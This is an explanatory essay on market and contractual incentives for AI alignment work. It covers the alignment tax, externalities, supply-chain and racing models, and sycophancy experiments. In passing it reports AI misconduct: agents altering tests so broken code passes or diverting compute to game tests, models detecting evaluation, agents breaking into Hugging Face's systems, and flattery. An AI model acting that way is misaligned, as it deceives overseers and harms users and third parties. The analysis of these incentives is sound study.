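# Market and contractual incentives for AI alignment work

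## What alignment work is and who pays for it

AI alignment work is the research, training, testing and monitoring that aims to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. The developer usually pays for it, but much of the benefit goes to customers, competing companies, and people who never bought anything from the developer. Standard economic theory predicts that a company in that position will do too little of the work. The size of the shortfall depends on how much customers and competition already reward the work, and on how much incentive outside funding, purchasing rules, courts, insurers and auditors can add.

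Alignment work is necessary because training alone does not reliably produce the behaviour a developer wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey that over 100 experts helped to prepare, gives the example of a model that learns by predicting the next word of a text. Its developer wants an accurate and helpful product, and that goal only partly overlaps with predicting text well. Further training narrows the gap, but a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language that was rare in the training data.

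### Whose goals count

Defining alignment as a system acting as "intended" leaves open whose intentions matter. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper for public-interest institutions that support the field, defines alignment as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. Its term "alignment efforts" includes funding for the technical work as well as the work itself. Separating the two is useful when asking who pays.

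*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) draws a distinction that matters more for the economics. A system has what they call direct alignment (or operator alignment) when its goals match those of the person or company that runs it, regardless of the effect on others. It has social alignment when its goals also take account of everyone it affects.

Operator alignment can fail when the operator works out what she wants, when she conveys it to the system, or when the system turns it into actions. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a phone's owner tells its assistant to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., meaning his brother, and it calls his boss because the brother is listed as Jonathan. In another, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, and it makes them more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, operator alignment has failed because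 he set the goal too narrowly. If he learns of it and carries on, the model is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. The software and the damage are the same in both cases, but only in the first does Mark have a reason of his own to fix the model.

Social alignment is also harder to define because people disagree about what they want. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule short of dictatorship is sure to combine their preferences into one consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit use a partial standard, under which a system is socially aligned if it respects the rankings on which society broadly agrees. This standard covers serious accidents, because almost everyone wants to avoid them.

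Operator alignment and social alignment overlap, so they don't divide neatly into work that customers pay for and work that is short of money. In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a prospectus for a public sale of its shares. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned in the prospectus that a model could act against its user's intent, for instance by gaining access to a third party's systems. Both the user and the third party want that fault fixed, but only the user is a customer.

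### The bill and the beneficiaries

Most of the direct cost is for staff and computing power, which the developer could otherwise use to make a more capable model. The developer also pays for training data, such as examples of good and bad answers, and for a written specification of how the model should behave. Testing before release includes benchmarks (standardised tests) and red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack the model to find its weak points. Bengio and colleagues list further tasks that continue for as long as the model is on sale, including monitoring its use, vetting users and recording incidents.

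Developers bear two large indirect costs, one when they remove or restrict features that are too risky and the other when they delay releases. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A company with sales like that gives up a good deal of revenue when it holds a new model back for another month of tests.

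Alignment work gives the developer a product that works better and has fewer public failures. Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Customers get a tool they can rely on. Rival developers can use any published method, and the public is less likely to be harmed by a system it may never have used.

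### The alignment tax

The developer's burden is usually called the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an equally useful unaligned one. EA Forum's *alignment tax*, a topic entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines it simply as the additional cost. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, an entry on another site where alignment researchers publish, measures it by lost performance and describes two extremes. With no tax, alignment takes nothing away from performance, so nobody has a reason to release an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, an aligned system is useless, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. The entry describes the real tax as probably somewhere between the two.

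Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described two responses to the alignment tax in a 2020 talk, *Current work in AI alignment*, which the EA Forum entry summarises. The first is to find ways of paying the tax, either by persuading individual companies to bear the cost or by helping a group coordinate so that all its members bear it. The second is to reduce the tax, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that people already know how to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

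The responses support each other, because a smaller tax requires less willingness to pay. A company can decide on its own to pay its tax, but research that lowers the tax for the whole industry mostly benefits companies other than the one that funded it.

Developers treat the tax as real. In its prospectus, as quoted by Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" against competitors without similar constraints. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence of how large the tax is.

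### Externalities and public goods

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision or sale that causes it. Korinek and Balwit give surveillance and unfair screening of job applicants as harmful examples. They also give a beneficial one, a tool for scientific discovery that is worth far more to society than its developer earns from it. Alignment work has beneficial externalities too, because it spares outsiders harm and they pay nothing for it.

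Published alignment research is a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and nobody can shut out those who haven't paid. Suppose a new training method costs $50 million to develop and would save each of four developers $20 million. Together they would gain $80 million, yet none would fund it alone, and each would prefer that another go first. Keeping the method secret would only partly solve the funder's problem, because the method would still cost more than it saves that company. It would also leave the other three to repeat the work or go without. Some alignment work has much less of this problem. For example, a red team's list of faults in one model is useful mainly to the company that sells that model.

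Bengio and colleagues argue that market failures weaken companies' incentives to invest in safety, especially when harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to its source. Many harms from AI also fall on third parties, such as people whose intimate images are generated without their consent. The cost of developing the product then leaves out these harms, and companies may invest too little in research and other efforts to reduce them. The paper says that competition on speed and unclear legal liability make the problem worse. It infers this possible underinvestment from the structure of the market and does not estimate its size.

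Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, an opinion piece in Fortune, objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The criticism is slightly harsh, since a prospectus legally exists to inform investors, and CBS News did find in this one a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Still, the imbalance is to be expected, because harm to the public affects shareholders only when it leads to lawsuits, lost business, or the need to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", a phrase from the filing quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. How much alignment work is worth the company's money depends on the size of these costs.

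### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. A developer spends x million dollars a year on alignment work. The probability of a serious accident in that year is 0.10·e^(−x/100), so it is 10% with no spending and halves with every additional 69 million dollars. An accident does 10 billion dollars of harm. The developer expects to pay or lose a fraction s of this amount (the developer's share of harm), and other people bear the rest.

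In millions of dollars, the developer's expected cost for the year is its spending plus its share of the expected harm:

C(x) = x + s · 10,000 · 0.10 · e^(−x/100) = x + 1,000·s·e^(−x/100)

The cost is lowest where one more million of spending saves the developer exactly one million. Setting the derivative, 1 − 10s·e^(−x/100), to zero gives

x = 100·ln(10s), and x = 0 if s is 0.1 or less.

The first million dollars spent lowers the accident probability by about a tenth of a percentage point, which prevents about 10 million dollars of expected harm. The developer saves only its share, s, of that amount, or 10s million dollars. If s is a tenth or less, the developer spends nothing, because it would save no more than it spent.

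| Developer's share of harm (s) | Spending on alignment work | Yearly accident probability | Expected harm to everyone | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $230 million | 1% | $100 million | $330 million |
| 0.5 | $161 million | 2% | $200 million | $361 million |
| 0.2 | $69 million | 5% | $500 million | $569 million |
| 0.1 | $0 | 10% | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |

Even a developer that bears all the harm accepts a 1% risk, because reducing the risk further would cost more than it saved. This fits Korinek and Balwit's point that society generally wants externalities to be weighed properly, not all eliminated.

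Suppose the developer with a share of 0.2 raised its spending from 69 million to 230 million dollars. Its own expected cost would rise by 81 million, while everyone else's expected loss would fall by 320 million, from 400 million to 80 million. In principle, outsiders could pay the developer to do the extra work and still be much better off. In practice, they are numerous and scattered, many don't know they are at risk, and each benefits just as much if somebody else pays.

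The sums are modest for a large developer. Anthropic spent 7.3 billion dollars on computing in 2025 and took in 16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. So 230 million is about 3% of that computing bill, or less than two days of that revenue. But the formula does not include revenue, so even a rich company spends nothing if its share is 0.1.

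### What the example leaves out

Revenue is the most obvious omission. If buyers pay more for a safer product, the developer has a reason to spend on safety that does not depend on accidents, and even the company with a share of 0.1 may spend a fair amount. Rivals are also missing. A developer that fears arriving second has a further reason to limit safety work, because that work takes time, and its own care does not prevent accidents that other companies cause.

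The example also assumes that the developer knows what its spending will achieve, which no real developer does. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, and that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use. Let q be the probability that the spending works as described, and 1 − q the probability that it does nothing. The best level of spending is then 100·ln(10sq) million dollars. If q is 0.5, a developer that bears all the harm cuts its budget from $230 million to $161 million, and one that bears a fifth of the harm cuts its budget from $69 million to nothing.

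Finally, the developer in the example cares only about its own costs, but some companies have promised more. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Directors who took this duty seriously would act as if s were larger than lawsuits and lost sales make it. thezvi, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. The duty is general enough that a company could meet it whether or not it was willing to bear those costs.

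### Ways to change the result

Outsiders who want more alignment work can try to raise the share of harm that the developer bears, mainly through liability law. In the example, raising that share from 0.2 to 0.5 increases spending from 69 to 161 million dollars and cuts the risk from 5% to 2%. Outsiders can instead pay for the work. A fund that covered half of every dollar would have the same effect on spending as doubling the developer's share, so with a share of 0.2, spending would rise to 139 million dollars.

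A large buyer can also make the work a condition of sale. The developer at 0.2 would spend the full 230 million if the contract were worth more to it than the 81 million it loses by doing so. This only helps if the buyer can tell whether the developer has done the work, and a fund that pays for the work or a court that has to judge it faces the same difficulty. This is why there is interest in making alignment work visible, for example through audits. Visibility does not change s, but it lets customers pay more for a safer system and refuse an unchecked one.

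## How much alignment customers will pay for

A business that buys an AI model wants it to follow instructions. If a coding agent (a model that carries out programming tasks on its own) deletes a customer's database, or alters a test so that broken code passes, the customer has bought a bad product. The best argument for leaving alignment to the market is that many faults alignment researchers study are also faults customers complain about, so a developer that fixes them can charge more and keep more customers.

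In the running example, if customers together pay $10 million more a year for every percentage point the developer takes off the accident probability, this affects its spending as much as raising its share of the harm by 0.1. A developer with a share of 0.1 would then spend $69 million instead of nothing. This works even if customers have no interest in alignment, as long as they notice the difference.

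### What alignment has cost in performance

OpenAI had an early success of this kind in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Paid labellers wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. They then ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to give answers that the second model scored highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

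Labellers preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, later estimated that the full cost of this extra work, including engineers and labellers, was 5 to 20% of the product's total cost.

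The training also carried an alignment tax, in that the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers reversed much of this decline by mixing some of the original text-prediction training into the new training.

Every large developer now trains its chat models with some version of the method used for InstructGPT. It is still unclear how further alignment work will affect performance, and the effect varies with the model and the method. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that RLHF lowered the test scores of small models but raised some scores of larger ones. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) studied models trained to reason at length before answering, and found that further training made them safer but clearly worse at reasoning.

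Other researchers are trying to reduce the tax. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) cites two methods, one from Niu et al. (2026) and one from Sun et al. (2026). Both restrict safety training to parameter changes that should, to a first approximation, not affect the model's other abilities.

### Alignment windfalls

Some people in the field call work like InstructGPT an alignment windfall, the opposite of an alignment tax. A windfall is an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful future systems and to raise its profits within about a year. Interpretability tools, which help people understand what happens inside a model, may qualify because engineers can also use them to find bugs. Another candidate is a research assistant that breaks a literature review into steps the user can check. Its customers pay for accuracy, so the company has no separate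 safety budget to cut.

According to this argument, companies try many ideas, keep the profitable ones and drop whatever slows them down, so alignment methods that cost money are at risk whenever competition increases. Someone who wants more alignment work should therefore look for profitable methods and publicise them, because a company that finds one has good reason to keep it secret.

This is a sensible way to choose between research projects, but it is little help in estimating how much of the necessary work will pay. A one-year horizon favours work on faults that customers meet every week, and gives a company little reason to prepare for a failure that has never happened or to check whether a model behaves well only during tests. RLHF itself fits the definition imperfectly, because it trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, and people sometimes rate bad answers highly.

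### How payment reaches the developer

Many people use frontier models through products that other companies have built on them. Tsoy uses a mathematical model, rather than market data, to study how much safety the companies in such a supply chain will pay for. In the paper's example, competing travel agencies use the same developer's chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the developer loses nothing directly.

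The companies move in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the developer.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add itself.
4. The agencies compete for travellers by choosing how much to sell.

The investment takes the form of training data, and it lowers an agency's costs along the curve

c = a + b/n^β

Here c is the agency's cost per unit sold and n is the amount of safety data behind its chatbot. a is the cost that would remain even with unlimited data, b is the part that data can remove, and β sets how quickly that part falls as n grows. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the removable cost, but reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much. The agency's own data count in full towards n. The developer's data count for less because they are less specific to travel, but they help every agency.

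A safer chatbot is worth more to an agency, and the developer gets part of that value through the fee it negotiates. Its share depends on its bargaining power. With a flat subscription and equal bargaining power, it gets half. Charging per unit of text brings in less, because it raises the agency's cost of every sale. Tsoy finds that developers therefore invest more in safety under subscriptions.

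Competition pushes the agencies to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency that lowers its accident costs can sell more, and some of those sales come from its rivals. According to Tsoy's formulas, if four agencies offer moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β is 0.5, half of what an agency gains from lower costs is profit that its rivals lose. Each agency therefore aims for about 60% more safety data than would maximise the four agencies' combined profit. This is still good for travellers. The level that maximises profits and travellers' benefits combined is about 8% higher than what the agencies aim for, and they exceed it only when competition is more intense.

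The developer, by contrast, collects too little safety data. It pays the whole cost but receives only part of the value, because it invests before the fee negotiations start. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, and that quadrupling its data doubles the data's value to an agency. As long as the agencies still add data of their own, the developer collects a quarter of the amount that would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to collect more, but each negotiates alone.

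In this case the finished chatbots are no less safe, because the agencies do the work the developer left out. But four companies waste effort repeating what the developer could have done once. Travellers get a less safe product only when the developer's best investment would have exceeded what the agencies would pay for themselves.

Tsoy's results cover only frequent, fairly small errors that become rarer as data accumulate, and the paper explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A business can learn from experience what bad legal advice costs it, but it has no experience of a disaster that would bankrupt it. The model also assumes that the agencies are alike and that AI does not let one of them drive out the rest. It includes no reward for reaching the market first, so it leaves out races between developers.

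### When a weak rule lowers safety

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces total investment as long as the companies stay in the market. The result is different in an earlier model of the same supply chain, from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). In that model, one developer and one downstream firm share the revenue from a product. The developer builds an AI model with some level of safety, and the firm then raises that level. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level, and each company's cost is the square of its own contribution.

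If a developer and a downstream firm split the revenue equally and face no regulation, each contributes 0.25, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875. If a regulator then requires the downstream firm alone to reach 0.49, slightly less than the market already provides, the developer can stop investing because the firm has to meet the requirement anyway. Safety falls to 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the firm's falls to 0.0049, barely enough to keep it in business.

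Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind exists whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. They also show how a better rule avoids the problem. If the law requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Both would have liked this from the start, but neither could trust the other to keep to it.

Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the deal probably matters a lot. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their shares of revenue before anyone invests, so a developer that leaves work to the downstream firm keeps its full share. In Tsoy's model, they agree on the fee after the developer invests, and a developer that did less gets a lower fee. Whether a weak rule would backfire in practice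 therefore depends partly on how often companies renegotiate their contracts.

### Prices and diverted computing power

The owner of a misaligned system also loses the work the system should have done. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a theoretical study from the Bank for International Settlements, examines whether this loss can restrain the AI's behaviour. It describes firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without producing working software. The owner knows the agent's objective but cannot control how it uses the capacity.

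The agent's objective is to maximise

m · profit(a) + ψ · log(1 + b/b₀)

where a is the capacity it uses for the firm and b is the capacity it diverts. The second term is a score from the unauthorised task. The number ψ sets how heavily this score weighs against profit, and b₀ sets how quickly the gains from further diversion shrink. The remaining term, m, is the fraction of profit that the firm can expect to keep once the risk of an economy-wide accident is taken into account.

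Falling wages limit diversion. When agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful computing for employees to work with, so they want fewer of them. The number of workers is fixed in the model, so wages fall until everyone has a job. With useful computing scarcer and labour cheaper, the next unit of useful work is more profitable. An agent therefore gives up more profit by diverting capacity, and diverts less than it would have at the old wage.

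Shared risk weakens this effect. In Pinter's model, diversion raises the risk of an accident that would destroy part of every firm's income but would not reduce the agents' scores on the unauthorised task. As the risk rises, useful work becomes less attractive by comparison, so agents divert more, which raises the risk further.

The economy can then settle at very different levels of diversion. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, agents may divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity under the same conditions. The probability of a common accident is roughly 14% at the lowest level and 99% at the highest. Pinter chose extreme values for this example, in which an accident destroys 99% of output.

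Price discipline also works only if profit is part of the agent's objective, and that assumption may be wrong. If training had produced an agent that pursued only its test score, a change in wages would not affect its behaviour.

Pinter then lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for broken code. In the model, when every firm verifies more, useful production grows and wages rise. Useful AI work becomes less profitable, which cancels part of the benefit. Firms would do slightly too much verification without the common risk, but with it they could do too much or too little.

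In this model, the clearest market failure is that firms spend too much on computing capacity relative to verification. If they all shifted a small amount of spending from capacity to verification, starting from the levels they choose on their own, people would be better off. Output would hardly change, because better control makes up for the smaller stock of computing, and both diversion and the risk of an accident would fall. Each firm ignores most of this benefit because its own choice barely affects the shared risk.

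The size of that mistake is unknown. Pinter asked four frontier language models for plausible values and collected twelve sets of answers. With the models' central estimates, agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, and the yearly probability of a common accident is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Two of the models' more pessimistic scenarios imply accident probabilities of about 68% and 83%. None of these figures is evidence about real AI agents, because the language models had not measured how much capacity agents divert, and repeated answers from four systems trained on much of the same text are not twelve independent observations. Pinter also points out that the low diversion in the central estimates is largely an input, since the survey asked how much agents would divert if there were no common risk. Pinter describes the exercise as exploratory and suggests estimating the paper's model from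 data on what agents do.

### What buyers cannot check

In all three models, whoever pays for safety can tell how much of it there is, or at least what it saves, but real customers often can't. Economists distinguish between qualities buyers can inspect before a purchase, qualities they discover through use, and credence qualities, which they can't check even after use. For example, a patient who recovers after an operation may never know whether it was necessary.

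Some aspects of alignment are easy to check. A company can try a model on its own documents before signing a contract and soon find out whether the model follows instructions. Resistance to rare failures is much closer to a credence quality, because a customer that has used a model for a year without an accident may have bought a safe system or may have been lucky. If each customer independently has a 10% chance of an accident in a year, about nine in ten will see none that year. Good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested.

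Customers who can't check whether a developer has made a model safer will pay less for that work than it is worth to them. Suppose a customer would pay an extra $1 million a year for a model without a certain dangerous fault, and removing the fault costs the developer $600,000 per customer. Only half of the developers that claim to have removed it have done so. The customer can't tell which, so it offers at most $500,000. Honest developers would lose money at that price, so they stop doing the work, and the claim becomes worthless. No sale takes place, even though the customer would have paid enough to cover the cost.

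Reputation gives developers some reason to be honest, since one that hopes to sell for many years could lose future sales if customers catch it lying. But customers have to discover the fault and trace it to the right company. A downstream firm may not know whether an error came from the developer's model or from changes the firm made to it.

Sales figures don't show how much companies pay for safety, because they reflect the value of the whole product. Anthropic's models, for example, differ from a rival's in price and abilities as well as safety record. A better measurement would compare what similar customers pay for the same model with and without an additional safeguard. This would still cover only safeguards that buyers understand, which they may value mainly for preventing embarrassing mistakes.

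### Demand for flattery

Customers sometimes prefer the less aligned product. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, can raise ratings and repeat use while making the model's advice worse. This gives the developer a commercial reason not to fix it.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days, after users complained that it was absurdly flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened an existing check on flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

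The withdrawal is evidence that public pressure can quickly correct a blatant fault. Milder flattery is harder to notice, and experiments suggest that people like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first compared 11 models with human advisers. On general personal questions, the models endorsed what the user had done 47% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

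They then ran two randomised experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read an AI response that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

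| Effect of the flattering AI, compared with the critical one | Imagined quarrel | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |

Participants called the AI objective or fair about equally often in both groups. Those who had received slanted advice did not recognise it, so sycophancy is partly a credence problem as well. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and draws the same broad conclusion.

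The numbers probably overstate how much a developer would lose by offering honest advice. The live experiment compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A tactful, balanced adviser might have scored better. The participants also gave their ratings after a single session and did not spend their own money. A business that loses money on bad advice has more reason to want criticism than someone seeking support after an argument.

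Even so, the direction of the effect is a problem for the product-quality argument. A developer that trains its models on users' immediate reactions will get more of whatever users reward, and here they rewarded answers that made them less willing to repair a relationship. Cheng and colleagues used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, released months before the faulty update, to write the flattering responses in the first experiment, so OpenAI's ordinary product was already sycophantic enough to have these effects.

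### People outside the sale

The other person in each of those quarrels had no say in which chatbot the user chose. If the user doesn't apologise, some of the harm falls on that person, while the developer gets a satisfied customer. Better information would not solve this problem, because a user who knew exactly how the chatbot worked might still prefer to hear that he was right.

The same is true of larger accidents. Pinter gives the example of a test in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was not a customer of the agents that harmed it.

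The travel agencies in Tsoy's model buy safety to avoid penalties and lost reputation, so a harm that brings them neither doesn't affect what they spend. Tsoy adds consumers' uncompensated harm in an appendix, which changes the level of safety that is best for society but not the level the companies choose.

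## How competition between developers changes spending on safety

A developer that tests a model for three more months gives its rivals that time to catch up or pull ahead. If customers and investors favour whoever releases first, the delay costs the developer far more than the testers' wages. In this kind of race, developers may cut safety work even if all of them would prefer a safer industry. Tsoy's travel agencies also competed, but they gained customers by making fewer mistakes, so competition led them to spend more on safety.

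### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes this problem with a small mathematical model. Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and the winner's s is the probability that its system causes no disaster.

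Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind which team wins safely, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that n teams all choose the same s without knowing anyone's capability, even their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e·s to it, so it gains δ·e·s/μ. The cut also makes its system more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n, so it expects to lose δ/n. The gain equals the loss when

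s = μ/(n·e)

and teams take full precautions if this is 1 or more.

In the model, μ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners in deciding the race. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%. With four teams, it rises to 75%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because teams then gain less of an advantage by cutting corners.

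More information can increase the danger. If two fully hostile teams can see each other's capabilities, the weaker one will drop all its precautions to catch up. The leader can then stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. With μ = 1, the average lead is a third, so the average probability of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when neither team knows anything about capabilities.

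A race also reduces spending on alignment in the running example. Suppose each million dollars of alignment work also costs the developer d million dollars in expected profit, because it delays a release. The developer's expected cost becomes (1 + d)·x + 1,000·s·e^(−x/100), where s is again its share of the harm, and this cost is lowest when it spends 100·ln(10s/(1 + d)) million dollars. If d is 1, a developer that bears half the harm cuts its spending from $161 million to $92 million, and its yearly accident probability doubles from 2% to 4%. A developer that bears a fifth of the harm cuts its spending from $69 million to nothing.

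### When rivals might cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe competition between AI developers as a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if they were all careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful. When one company speeds up by cutting safety work, its rivals expect to fall behind, so they have a reason to cut theirs too. The companies could keep cutting until winning is barely worth the effort.

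Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they don't usually compete by abandoning safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have made failures expensive for them. The running example supports this, because a developer that bears all the harm still spends $161 million on safety when d is 1.

The argument also depends on there being an advantage to arriving first. An early company can patent its methods or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and staff. A later one can copy the leader's research, see what customers want, and wait until the rules are clearer. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better in other industries, and say their paper analyzes more pessimistic scenarios. They also point out that the race may never end.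 If it doesn't, a leader far ahead of its rivals has less reason to trade safety for speed.

By cooperation they mean that companies keep up an acceptable level of safety work while still competing on everything else. They expect this to be more likely under five conditions:

- Developers trust each other to be careful.
- They all gain a lot if everyone is careful.
- A careful developer loses little if its rivals are careless.
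- A careless developer gains little when its rivals are careful.
- They all lose a lot if everyone is careless.

Trust can't do much without the other conditions. Suppose two careful developers earn 10 each and two careless ones earn 4 each. If only one is careless, it earns 13 and the careful one earns 2. Carelessness then pays better whatever the rival does, so even complete trust doesn't help. If fines or lost customers reduce the 13 to 9, a developer can expect to earn more by being careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above two-thirds. If the careful developer also loses less to a careless rival, earning 3.5 instead of 2, that threshold falls to one-third.

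### The price of a month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much safety a developer would want in return for waiting a month. The paper covers an imagined "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research throughout the period. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. Developers in this model can therefore sacrifice time but not their safety budgets.

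Slower research lowers risk because developers know more about safety by the time they reach each level of capability, but it also raises risk because they spend more months running dangerous models. With Gan's inputs, the net effect is lower risk.

Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard H, which is the sum of the monthly risks. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means 75%. Let V be the amount by which H falls if every developer arrives a month later. One of N equal developers decides whether to wait another month as follows:

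1. If it waits alone, H falls by V/N, because its systems produce only one Nth of the danger. A catastrophe would destroy all N companies, so this protects its rivals as well, but it counts only the benefit to itself.
2. Its profits arrive a month later, which costs it a fraction r of their value. In the paper's scenario r is 0.25%.
3. It is also less likely to win the commercial prize for leading the industry. With N equal rivals, its chance of winning falls by κ·(1/N)·(N − 1)/N. The number κ measures how strongly the result depends on arrival dates. The prize is worth Nπ times what the developer expects to have at the end, where π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Multiplying the two gives a loss of κ(N − 1)π/N.
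4. It waits only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three developers, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A racing developer therefore accepts another month of delay only if the same delay by everyone would cut cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points.

If a shared rule delays all three together, H falls by the full V and nobody falls behind a rival, so the only loss is r. Waiting the month is then worthwhile if V is at least 0.25%, about one thirty-third of the racing figure. The table shows the results if racing leads to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

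| Case | Computing used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

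### How much of the race the prize explains

Racing developers go too fast in this model because they compete for a prize and because each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. The estimated effect of each cause depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. Removing it after developers already have to count all the danger they create closes only 39%. The average is 65%.

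The order of the causes matters because their effects multiply. A single developer that delays by a month loses 2.5% through lost chances at the prize. It counts only a third of the benefit of waiting, so the total benefit must be three times as large, or 7.5%, to justify the delay. A policy that made developers pay for the harm they cause others would therefore also reduce the prize's effect on their decisions.

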